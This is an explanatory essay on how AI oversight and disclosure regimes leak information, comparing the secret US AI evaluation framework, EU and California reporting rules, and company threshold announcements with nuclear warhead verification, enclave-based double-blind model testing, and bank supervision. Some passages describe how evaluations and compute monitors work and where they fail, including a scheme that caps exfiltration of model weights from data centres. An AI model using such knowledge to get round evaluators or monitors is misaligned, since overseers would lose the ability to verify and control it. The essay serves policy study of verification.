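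Officials finished the detailed framework by their August deadline but didn't publish it. According to The Next Web, the tests and the threshold are classified. The framework itself isn't, but an official said the White House wouldn't necessarily "broadcast" it to everyone. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the records and in September received 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce the key documents in November.

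The government has good reasons to keep the test itself secret. A list of the attacks that the NSA tries would help attackers, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to score just below the threshold. Secrecy also reduces leakage. Suppose the government reviews every model at or above a certain level. If Birch knows that this level is 9, learning whether Alder's model is covered gives Birch 1 bit of information. If Birch knows only that the level lies between 5 and 13, with each value equally likely, the same news gives 0.6 bits on average.

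However, the companies best placed to exploit such news may also know the threshold. The order allows agencies to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the framework. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, the White House mostly left out smaller and open-source developers when it previewed the finished version. The secrecy therefore probably protects Alder best from the companies that pose the least threat to it.

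Keeping the test secret also doesn't hide the date of a review. Suppose Birch thought Alder equally likely to release its next model to partners on any day in the next six months, and then hears that the government has just received access. Alder must be planning a release within 30 days, so Birch gains 2.6 bits of information about its schedule. If Birch knows that Alder uses the full 30 days, it learns the exact date, which is 7.5 bits in total. Birch also learns that the model is above the NSA's threshold, even if it doesn't know where that threshold is. Birch could hear even earlier that Alder had asked whether a model was covered, because developers may ask while the model is in development.

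News of this kind has already leaked. On 25 June, before the framework existed, a source revealed that the government had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI launched the limited preview the next day, so rivals gained only a day's notice, whereas a leak at the start of a 30-day review would have given them a month. The day before, Moon (2026), in *US Government Reportedly Urging Meta To Share Its AI Models*, had covered reports that officials were pressing Meta to submit its models for review, which suggested that Meta hadn't yet agreed.

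OpenAI then narrowed the range further by announcing that the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had not crossed the company's "Cyber Critical" threshold. It explained that in tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the model found starting points for an exploit but didn't produce a working one, as Fortune (2026) reported. From the two pieces of news, a rival could infer that the model was strong enough at hacking to worry the government but too weak to meet OpenAI's definition of critical. The browser results showed more precisely where the model fell within that range, and they came from OpenAI's explanation rather than the verdict itself.

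### Whether anyone can trust a hidden test

Critics of the framework object that nobody outside can check it. Londoño (2026) argues in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that an evaluation should provide a second opinion on a developer's safety claims, but if the criteria and the evaluators are both secret, the public can't tell a sound approval from a political favour. He accepts secrecy for details that would help an attacker. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 groups make a similar allowance for security but ask the government to publish the framework's standards, requirements and structure. In a separate statement, Americans for Responsible Innovation compared the framework to bank regulation, where outside auditors have to know how a violation is defined.

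This objection would be even stronger against a compliance agreement. The US framework mainly gives the government early warning, which it can do without convincing anyone else, but a verdict for Birch has to convince Birch. If Alder passes a test whose threshold Birch doesn't know, Birch can't tell whether Alder has held back at all, or whether the attestor applied the same limit to both.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes a compromise borrowed from export controls. For decades the US government published simple thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, so that companies knew which rules applied to them, but kept its methods of assessment classified. For AI, it could publish a screen based on computing power or capability and keep the detailed tests secret. She warns that a compute threshold is only a screen, because a developer can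 plan its training to stay just under it, more efficient algorithms make it obsolete, and further training that uses little compute can add dangerous abilities without crossing it. For the same reasons, a rival that learned only that a model had passed a compute screen would know less about the model's abilities than one that learned the result of a hacking test.

De Mooy also argues that the government shouldn't classify the existence, duration or outcome of reviews. She wants it to publish at least yearly statistics and a prompt notice whenever a review leads to a restriction. Yearly totals would leak little if several developers had models under review, but a prompt notice about an unreleased model would tell rivals that the model existed and was good at something the NSA considers dangerous. For models that pass, the government could confirm the review on release day, when the date is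 no longer secret. The length of the review would still be revealing, because a review that took the full month presumably raised more questions than one that took a week.

### Notices in Europe and summaries in California

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model crosses this threshold or the developer learns that it will. Developers book computing power well ahead, so they usually know before training ends that a model will cross it. The Commission can therefore learn about a model long before customers do.

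The Commission must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. For a leading developer, an entry reveals almost nothing about capability. Epoch AI had already counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025. If Birch was 98% sure that Alder's next model would exceed that threshold, seeing it on the list gives Birch 0.03 bits of information. If Birch thought a newcomer had only a 10% chance of training such a model, the newcomer's entry gives Birch 3.3 bits. A fixed threshold therefore leaks less as more developers train models above it, and the Commission would restore some of the leak by raising it.

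The date is more sensitive. If the Commission listed each model as soon as it received the notice, Birch could work out to within about two weeks when Alder had committed to a large run. If the run could have come at any time in the year, the date would reveal 4.7 bits. If the Commission waits until the model is on the market, the entry's date reveals nothing more. The Act doesn't fix a day for adding each model, so the leak depends on when the Commission lists them in practice.

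California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses a regular reporting schedule instead. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set out in writing. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests. Because they follow a regular schedule, even a rival that knew when one was sent could not tell from the date when a training run had ended.

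The law also requires developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a transparency report. They may redact both to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe each redaction's character and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow. Redactions have the same drawback as METR's flags, since an unusual one shows a rival where to look.

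Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly report that pools and anonymises this information. Anonymity will be hard to achieve because very few companies are large enough to face the full set of duties. If the report mentions one incident and there are six possible companies, each company that wasn't involved can narrow the source to the other five. An entry about a swarm of AI agents attacking outside computer systems would identify OpenAI, whose incident was in the news.

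| Rule | What starts the clock | Who learns first | What reaches the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| US framework | The developer's planned release | NSA and other federal agencies | Nothing routinely |
| EU notification | A run that crosses or will cross 10²⁵ FLOP | European Commission | A list of models |
| SB 53 risk summaries | The calendar | California's Office of Emergency Services | Nothing routinely |
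| SB 53 incident reports | An incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | Pooled, anonymised yearly report |

California's rules may not last in their current form, because Congress is still debating whether a federal law should override state laws (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

### When a company announces a threshold

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its policy required these for models that could substantially help someone with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had clearly ruled out this capability for every earlier model but could not do so for Opus 4, though it had not concluded that Opus 4 had the capability.

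Such an announcement reveals a little less than confirmation that the threshold was crossed. Suppose a duty applies from level 9, and Alder is cautious and adopts the safeguards as soon as its tests can't rule out that level, which happens from level 7. Birch can infer from the announcement only that Alder is between levels 7 and 16, which is 0.7 bits of information, whereas "reached level 9" would give it 1 bit. Birch would also need to know how cautious Alder is before it could infer much from the date.

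Rivals learned something from the announcement that they couldn't easily have found by using the product. The new safeguards blocked the most dangerous answers, so an outside tester saw only the guarded model, whereas Anthropic had also tested versions without the safeguards. But the announcement came on launch day and revealed no plans. Anthropic had revealed some in February 2025, when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and wrote that there was a substantial probability that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards. That gave competitors three months' warning that the next model would likely be markedly better at biology. If Birch took "substantial" to mean 60%, the May announcement gave Birch only 0.7 bits of information about whether the safeguards applied.

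OpenAI followed the same pattern. In June 2025 it said that it expected its upcoming models to reach "High" capability in biology, the level at which its policy calls for extra safeguards. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer for the user, as its first "High" model in biology and chemistry. It called this a precaution because it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Rivals had known for a month to expect such a model, so here too the forecast revealed more about the company's plans than the verdict did.

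Anthropic's later judgments show how much a verdict reveals once every developer has passed the first threshold. In September 2026 it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its lower threshold, for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. More than a year after Opus 4, that can't have surprised competitors. In November it judged that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold, for novel weapons. This was more informative because it set an upper limit on a model whose full abilities in biology outsiders can't easily test. But like Anthropic's claim to be below a factor of two, "not crossed" doesn't reveal how close the model came. Mowshowitz agreed with the judgment but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in advance, and a competitor that shares his doubt would trust that limit less.

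### Anthropic's training delay

A company that wants credit for holding back has to say what it would otherwise have done. On 30 November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the disclosure. Anthropic moved the start from November to January, mainly to allow time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei added that no incident had prompted the decision, and that six weeks is a long delay when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

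Amodei gave both dates to make the delay credible and show its size. By then the old date was of little use to rivals, but the new one disclosed Anthropic's current plan. A competitor that guesses three months for pretraining and another three for the remaining training and testing can expect no new-generation model from Anthropic before July 2027. It can then decide whether to launch before that date or, as Amodei presumably hopes, take more time itself. Lotz reports that Anthropic would postpone the run further if necessary, which makes the estimate less reliable.

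Anthropic also revealed that it had moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to work such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Rivals can infer that its work on capabilities will slow somewhat, and perhaps which specialists might be open to a job offer. Amodei also wrote that the next generation needed "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". A potential thief could learn from this that Anthropic wanted better security, though Amodei didn't say where its existing security fell short.

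Even with this much detail, outsiders can't confirm that the delay was real. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining one group of models and be spending the time on later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose a fake pause. An embedded evaluator could check more reliably by comparing internal schedules with computing records. If Alder gave the attestor its training plan in advance, the attestor could confirm, once the resulting model was on sale, that the run had started at least six weeks behind schedule. The public would learn that Alder had delayed a run, but not when it would start its next one. But a developer could register an unrealistically early date and then get credit for missing it, so the attestor would have to judge whether the original plan was genuine.

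If every signatory had to meet the same security standard before starting a large training run, the attestor could check the standard without mentioning a schedule. In September, after earlier voluntary slowdowns, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Amodei wants a law that blocks the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. A refusal under such a law would reveal as much as a fail on a conditional commitment, so the regulator would have to be careful about announcing it.

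Anthropic is also adopting a 14-day wait between training any model that "advances the frontier" and using that model in research to improve later ones. This is a conduct commitment, but if the attestor confirmed each wait separately, the confirmations would reveal when Anthropic trained those models, as triggered checks would. A quarterly statement that Anthropic had observed all required waits would not reveal how many such training runs there had been, or whether there had been any.

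### What to disclose before a training run

Under some proposals, developers would deliberately reveal their plans. At the 2024 Seoul summit, sixteen companies promised to assess their models' risks before and during training and to be open about how they did so, except where openness would increase risk or expose commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists what developers could share before a training run begins, either publicly or only with trusted bodies such as their home governments. He argues that advance notice would let evaluators, cyber-defence agencies and public services prepare, and he acknowledges most of the leaks in the last column of this table.

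| Item | What it is good for | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Evaluators can plan their work | The likely release date, and when to launch ahead of it |
| Computing power | Shows whether a run will cross a legal threshold | Likely capability and cost |
| Training data | Shows, for example, whether it includes biological sequences | Sources that the rival lacks or hasn't heard of |
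| Expected capability, and any threshold it may approach | Early warning of new risks | The developer's own forecast of a model that doesn't exist yet |
| Location, owner and size of the computing cluster | Reassures governments that there are no secret runs | Cost, and a target for attack |
| Security measures | Shows whether the weights are safe | Weak points |
| Evaluators, and the time they will have | Shows whether testing is serious | The minimum gap between the end of training and release |

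The items reveal more together than separately. Belfield points out that duration, computing power, data and expected capability should roughly fit one another, so a government can use each to check the rest. A rival can use the same relationships to fill in whatever a developer leaves out. Suppose Alder withholds its total computing power but discloses a 90-day run on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. If chips typically run at about 40% of their maximum during training, Birch can calculate that the run will use about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The parties to an agreement therefore have to choose the whole list at once, because approving items one at a time would overlook what they reveal in combination.

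For security, Belfield suggests that a company tell the public only whether its protections meet its commitments, and give its government the details, such as its rating on the five-level scale devised by the research organisation RAND. He is less worried about revealing where clusters are. A site that draws a gigawatt of power is too large to be economical for anything except training a frontier model, and its turbines or grid connection are often visible in satellite images, so keeping locations secret will protect clusters less as they grow.

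Governments need most of this information before the training run, but the public version could wait until the model's release, when the start date no longer matters. The amount of computing power used remains more useful to Birch, which can then test the model and calculate how much capability Alder got from each operation, a clue to how good Alder's methods are. Information about a valuable data source stays useful until Birch has the data, and a description of Alder's defences stays useful to a thief until Alder replaces them.

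## Systems built to release only a verdict

An attestor that reads a developer's plans and test results could pass them on or have them stolen. Engineers have tried to remove that risk by building systems that examine secret evidence and release only a result. Nuclear weapons laboratories began this work in the 1990s, and AI developers and auditors are now trying similar ideas.

### A light for plutonium

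In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began the Trilateral Initiative, a six-year study of how the agency could monitor plutonium and uranium from surplus weapons. The two countries wanted to show that the material had permanently left their weapons programmes. But some of it was still in weapon parts, and the IAEA's usual instruments would have revealed secrets about their design. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers from helping other states to make nuclear weapons, so revealing those secrets to the agency might also have broken the treaty.

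The partners first had to decide how much to prove. *The Trilateral Initiative*, by Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project, describes options that ranged from accepting only unclassified material to following warheads from the moment they left their missiles. The partners chose to accept classified items without trying to establish that they were warheads, because confirming that would have raised much greater security concerns.

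A method was developed only for plutonium. It reduced each inspection to three questions: whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more of it than an agreed mass (Mayhew, 2021, *Verification Is Possible*). An instrument called the AVNG would identify the plutonium from its gamma rays and estimate its mass from gamma rays and neutrons together. It would then compare each measurement with an unclassified threshold and show a green light for yes or a red one for no.

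Everything else stayed behind an information barrier, a combination of shielding, electronics and procedures. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes a specification that ruled out hard drives and required secret readings to be kept in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. One-way links carried only the permitted signals. If anyone opened the cabinet during a secret measurement, a separate circuit would cut the power and erase the data.

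Three lights can reveal at most three bits per container. An honest owner of weapons plutonium would get three green lights for every container, which would only confirm what it had already declared.

### Why the mass threshold was sensitive

The threshold for weapons-grade plutonium was at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240. Shea notes that the plutonium in both countries' weapons meets it. The threshold was therefore easy to publish, and inspectors learned nothing new about a particular design from a pass.

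The mass threshold was harder to set. In 2001, Langner and colleagues wrote that the partners hadn't yet defined it and that it would probably depend on the inventory. Shea describes a minimum mass set for each facility. Luke (2010) adds in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design* that the chosen attributes had sensitive aspects, but doesn't specify them.

Suppose every container at a site holds 6 kg of plutonium, and an inspector considers any mass up to 10 kg equally likely. If a container passes when it holds more than 2 kg, a pass reveals only about 0.3 bits about its mass, but the owner could remove almost 4 kg from each container and still pass. Raising the threshold to 5 kg would limit the removal to less than 1 kg per container, but a pass would then reveal 1 bit.

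Some of this would leak before any measurement. An owner won't accept a threshold that its genuine items would fail, so agreeing to 5 kg implies that they weigh more. Different thresholds at two sites would suggest that the sites store different parts. Alder has the same problem when it negotiates a capability limit.

MacArthur, Langner and colleagues report in *The Attribute Measurement Technique* that the AVNG, which Russian engineers built and demonstrated in Sarov in June 2009, used a mass threshold of 2 kg. A low, round threshold reveals little, but it leaves room for cheating. Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that once the thresholds are fixed, the owner knows exactly which diversions will go undetected.

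### Trusting a sealed box

MacArthur and colleagues concede that red and green lights do little to convince an inspector, since an owner could wire the green light to a battery. They therefore gave the instrument two modes. Inspectors could open the doors and see the full data when an unclassified sample was inside, but saw only the lights when the item was secret. This works only if the instrument measures the same way in both modes, so the designers kept any signal about the mode from reaching the detectors.

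Secrecy also made faults hard to diagnose. Two American prototypes had intermittent problems only in secure mode, when no diagnostic information was available, and engineers spent a long time looking for the causes. Langner and colleagues suggested displaying error codes that only the owner could read. Inspectors would see only "OK" or "not OK", which would also avoid the kind of error-message leak that Bleichenbacher exploited.

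Neither side wanted the other to supply the equipment. The owner would test any equipment the IAEA provided by undisclosed methods, and might refuse to return it or explain what was wrong. If the owner provided it, the IAEA would have to rule out tampering. The partners agreed to design, build and test the equipment together, but the project ended in 2002, after new governments in Washington and Moscow lost interest. Mayhew reports one unofficial cost estimate of $10 million a year, including equipment and inspectors. American and Russian scientists kept testing the AVNG until 2010, but the IAEA never used it in an inspection under the initiative.

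### Neutron images that cancel out

An information barrier still contains a secret measurement, which a hidden fault or deliberate modification could release. In *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers*, MacArthur writes that the best way to protect data is never to acquire it. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), by Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston, presents a way to verify warheads without acquiring the secret data.

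They had explained the principle two years earlier with marbles. Suppose Alder wants to show Birch that two bags contain the same number of marbles without revealing the number. Alder prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts an equal, randomly chosen number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Birch picks nine pairs and checks that they are equal. Alder then empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair. If the two totals match, the bags held the same number, but Birch can't tell how many marbles came from the bags and how many were already in the buckets.

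For a warhead, neutrons replace the marbles. A beam of neutrons passing through a warhead produces an image of its interior on an array of detectors. Each detector is a tube of gel in which some of the arriving neutrons create visible bubbles. Because the bubbles stay, the warhead's owner can partly fill a detector in advance. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, describe the procedure in detail:

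1. The two sides take a reference warhead from a randomly chosen deployment site, where it is likely to be genuine. They seal it and the item to be tested in containers.
2. They agree on a number, N, which is how many bubbles a detector would collect with nothing in the beam.
3. The owner privately works out how many bubbles a genuine warhead would produce in each detector. It preloads the detector with the rest, so that the two add up to N.
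4. The owner offers the detectors in pairs, and the inspector chooses which of each pair to use on the reference warhead and which on the test item.
5. They expose both items to the beam, and the inspector counts the bubbles.

Suppose N is 1,000. A detector behind a dense part of the warhead would collect 300 bubbles, so the owner preloads it with 700. One behind a thinner part would collect 800, so the owner preloads it with 200. After a genuine warhead has been in the beam, every detector shows about 1,000, so the image is flat and the inspector could have predicted it without any warhead. The counts vary randomly by about 32 (the square root of 1,000), and the owner includes the same kind of randomness in the preload so that the noise doesn't reveal anything.

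The inspector's choice in step 4 prevents the owner from preparing one set of detectors to suit a fake. With one fake and one genuine warhead, a dishonest owner has a 50% chance of being caught in each round. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested the method at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory (*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, 2016). In place of a warhead they used two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium under an aluminium hood, with seven detectors, one viewing angle and one neutron energy. They exposed each arrangement ten times, for about four minutes each time, and added up the bubbles in each detector, for which the agreed total was 1,191.

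| Arrangement under the hood | Chance that a matching item would deviate at least this much |
|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 47% |
| Left and right swapped | Less than 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added | Less than 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube removed | 3 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 1.3% |

The test easily caught three of the four fakes, but the fourth, an aluminium substitution, was borderline. A rule that wrongly rejects 1% of genuine items would have let it pass, while one that wrongly rejects 5% would have caught it. More bubbles or repeated tests would better distinguish this fake from genuine items. Philippe and colleagues say that further research with nuclear materials is needed.

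### What a failed match gives away

The final count in each detector is N plus the difference between the test item and the reference. If the two match, every count is N, whatever the warhead looks like inside. If they don't, the differences show up in the counts.

Suppose the owner puts an empty container in the beam by mistake. Each detector collects another 1,000 bubbles, so the one preloaded with 700 shows 1,700 and the one preloaded with 200 shows 1,200. The inspector can subtract 1,000 from each count to find the preloads, then subtract the preloads from 1,000 to get 300 and 800, the secret image of the real warhead.

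The owner's secrets are therefore safe only if the owner follows the procedure. Philippe and colleagues see this as a potential deterrent to cheating, but it also penalises honest mistakes. In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, the Sandia National Laboratories panel's review, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues warn that a slightly misplaced container would make the edges of internal parts visible. Even misalignments too small to cause a fail could together reveal information over many inspections if inspectors kept the counts. Inspectors would also want to see the system reject a fake to be sure it worked, but a rejection exposes the preload.

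(A false alarm caused purely by random noise is harmless in this respect, because the counts still contain nothing but noise.)

One remedy is to shuffle the detectors before the inspector counts the bubbles, so that the inspector can tell that something differs but not where. Marleau and colleagues caution that the spread of the counts might still reveal something. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* describes another approach, which is to hide the object behind a filter of unknown thickness. Inspectors can then estimate only the combined mass of the two, which is an upper limit on the object's mass. A filter containing one or two kilograms of plutonium would make that limit too high to be useful.

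Marleau and colleagues also point out that a match proves only that two items are alike. Without a reference warhead known to be genuine, an owner could pass the test by presenting identical empty containers.

### Google's double-blind test

If an AI evaluator sends its test questions to a developer's servers, the developer could see them and train its next model to answer them. If the developer instead sends its model's weights to the evaluator, it risks losing its most valuable asset. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot that avoided both risks, which Google DeepMind announced on 27 August 2026.

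The pilot used a secure enclave, part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The hardware also produces an attestation, a signed statement of which code is running. Both sides approve the code in advance, and their encrypted weights and questions enter only after the attestation shows the enclave is running that code.

Both sides may also want to hide parts of their code. The pilot's technical report, *Double Blind Evals*, proposes letting each side redact sections as long as the hidden parts can call only approved functions, none of which can reach the network. MINT Research's *AVERI tested Gemini on prompts Google was never allowed to see* explains that an evaluator can then approve code it can't read, because it knows the code can't send the evaluator's questions out.

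The scale was small. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was the cheapest of its family, more than a year old, and fitted on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The auditing institute AVERI tested it with unused questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. In a separate test, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to MINT Research, the technical report puts the extra computing cost below 5%, based on H100 measurements, and attributes most of the expense to legal agreements and code review.

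The enclave released encrypted results from AVERI's test, not only a verdict. AVERI alone decrypted and graded them, then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. The public got a description of the method but no safety score. A compliance system could reveal less by running the grading program inside the enclave and releasing only a pass or fail. Both sides would have to agree beforehand on a program that grades correctly, because nobody could look at the answers afterwards.

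The pilot also fell short of its design. Some of Google's proprietary code remained, and the technical report acknowledges that "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted." AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google's services also signed and checked the attestation. That may be good enough for an auditor working with a cooperative company, but Birch would be relying on Alder's computers for evidence about Alder. The Trilateral partners faced the same difficulty with equipment supplied by the owner.

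Larger models will be harder to test. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, notes that existing enclaves are generally unsuitable for running the most powerful models at scale, because their weights take up several terabytes. Two terabytes would fill the memory of 25 chips like the one in the pilot. Enclaves also offer limited protection against physical tampering, and a developer usually owns its data centre or rents from a company that wants to keep the developer as a customer.

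Progress has still been quick. In 2024, OpenMined, which makes the software used in the pilot, ran a trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute that tested only GPT-2, a model from 2019, on five rows of a public dataset. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, presents a prototype that issues a result to the public. The prototype runs safety benchmarks inside an enclave and lets users verify that the model they are talking to is the one that passed.

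### Proving what a model computed

Unlike enclaves, zero-knowledge proofs don't require trust in the company that makes the chips. A developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights, a short code that changes completely if even one weight changes. It could then attach a proof to each answer showing that a model with that fingerprint produced the answer. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights.

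An attestor could use this to confirm that Alder is running the same model that evaluators tested. A pass doesn't reveal how capable the model is. A fail also reveals less than in the neutron test, because Birch would learn from the different fingerprints only that Alder had changed its model, not how or by how much.

The obstacle is that producing such a proof has historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than running the model, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, though researchers have narrowed the gap over the past two years. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years. Researchers are also trying to extend the method to training, so that a developer could prove how much computing power a training run used.

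Checking a limit on computing power raises a further problem, because a developer can prove that it did one permitted calculation while hiding another. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes to control what leaves the data centre instead. All traffic passes through a device that records cryptographic fingerprints of the encrypted data. From time to time, the attestor picks an output at random and asks the developer to show that a permitted calculation on the recorded inputs would have produced nearly the same output. If a permitted calculation can predict nearly every word, the output can carry little information from a secret one.

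Suppose a data centre sends out a billion tokens (words or parts of words) a day, and a permitted calculation gives each one a 99% probability. Each token then carries 0.0145 bits of unexplained information, for a total of about 1.8 megabytes a day. If the developer could choose each token freely from a vocabulary of 100,000, the total would be about 2 gigabytes. At 1.8 megabytes a day, smuggling out the weights of even a small, one-gigabyte model would take a year and a half, but a ten-kilobyte summary of a research finding would take eight minutes. The cap therefore works far better against secretly trained models than against secretly discovered ideas.

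The proposal gives three ways to repeat a calculation without exposing it: the developer can rerun it inside an enclosure that the attestor controls, the attestor can rerun it inside an enclosure that the developer controls, or the developer can supply a zero-knowledge proof. A plan for a prototype has been outlined.

Cruder instruments could avoid some of these difficulties. Early research presented at the workshop used the power consumption of AI chips to identify the general kind of work they were doing. Such measurements are noisy, which can be an advantage in an agreement between rival states because it limits how much detail the sensor can leak.

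### What still gets out

A perfect enclave would protect Alder's weights, its individual answers and its exact score. This protection matters because, in Coe and Vaynman's model, the danger of exposing other secrets makes many arms agreements impossible. But as with any secure computation, Birch could still draw conclusions from the verdict, the date it was issued and the question asked.

If ten items match the reference warhead in an inspection, inspectors learn that the owner has at least ten more warheads of that type, even though they learn nothing about the design. The order and dates of the items' arrival could also show how fast the owner is dismantling them.

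Some of the designs limit these leaks as well:

| System | Question | Date | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVNG | Three tests agreed in advance | Access to the conversion plant once a year, but monitoring of containers from arrival | Three lights |
| Preloaded neutron detectors | Inspector chooses the angle | Not fixed | Flat image for a match, differences for a mismatch |
| Double-blind pilot | Both sides approve the code | Not fixed | Results go only to agreed recipients |
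| Compute verification proposal | Agreed policy, tested on random outputs | Periodic checks | Cap on unexplained data leaving the data centre |

In the neutron test, a genuine warhead produces the same flat image from every angle, even if the inspector chooses each angle after seeing earlier results. A search like the one that identified Alder's level in four questions would therefore reveal nothing more about the warhead. A check that Alder is running an approved model offers the same protection, but a check on a capability limit doesn't.

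For a capability limit, the attestor has to control the questions and dates by other means. It could load the agreed test and a fixed schedule into an enclave at the start of the year. The enclave could also add the random errors that differential privacy requires, so nobody would know whether a particular verdict was affected. The law can help by setting the schedule. From January 2028, Illinois will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission a yearly compliance audit and publish a summary.

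The compute proposal caps the developer's traffic rather than the attestor's report, but an agreement could similarly limit every report to one bit. This would rule out explanations, including ones a developer might want to give.

That would matter most after a false alarm. *Auditor in a box* notes that even parties who fully trust each other would still have to work out how to agree on what the box should do and what happens when it is wrong. If an enclave wrongly fails Alder, the obvious way for Alder to clear its name is to publish the score that the enclave was meant to hide. Glaser and colleagues would retest every warhead that failed, and an AI agreement could likewise require a second run of the same test before anyone announces a fail. Alder could then correct a random error without revealing its score, although a retest wouldn't help if the test itself were faulty.

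## Records from banks and drug trials

Bank supervisors and the boards that monitor drug trials also judge confidential evidence while investors try to guess what that evidence shows. Both have done this for decades, so economists have been able to measure how much outsiders infer and how the people under review behave.

US bank supervisors never publish their grades for individual banks. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, publishes stress-test results for each large bank. It also names the banks that borrowed from its emergency lending facility, but only after about two years.

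### Secret grades

Supervisors grade each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk (CAMELS), and give it an overall grade. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Using CAMELS Ratings to Monitor Bank Conditions*, only a bank's senior managers and the relevant supervisors know its grade, and the agencies never release it, even after a delay.

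Outsiders can still guess a good deal. In *Supervision as Information Production*, Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) used public data to predict similar secret ratings, those of the holding companies that own banks. Their model was right 70–80% of the time, though that is less impressive if most companies get the same rating, since always guessing the most common one would also do well. In the accompanying paper (2026), they show that supervisors also produce economically meaningful information beyond what is public, which is the only part that secrecy protects.

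The rest may be mostly bad news. Berger and Davies found in 1998 that the market anticipated upgrades in supervisors' ratings but reacted to downgrades only afterwards, possibly because managers with good news find ways to tell investors, as in the unraveling of voluntary disclosure.

A grade can also leak through its consequences. A poor rating can block a merger or trigger an order to fix problems, and outsiders may notice either. The Fed lends to sound banks under one programme and weaker banks under another, so when it eventually names a borrower from the second, readers can infer that the bank had a poor rating.

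The AI counterpart is a detailed grade that an attestor sends only to a regulator. Anthropic has likened METR's embedded evaluators to resident bank examiners, and they do have similar access, but they lack the examiners' powers. A secret grade is useful in banking because the supervisor can act on it by demanding more capital or restricting the bank's business. Birch would get no assurance from a grade it never saw unless someone with similar powers over Alder enforced the agreement.

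### Stress tests

In a stress test, the Fed calculates how much each large bank would lose in a hypothetical recession and uses the results to help set the bank's capital requirement. Morgan, Peristiani and Savino studied the first major test, which covered 19 institutions in 2009, in *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (2014). They found that investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks would need more capital, but not how much. Banks with larger shortfalls than expected had worse share-price returns. A bare pass or fail would therefore have told investors little, because most of the new information was in the size of the shortfalls.

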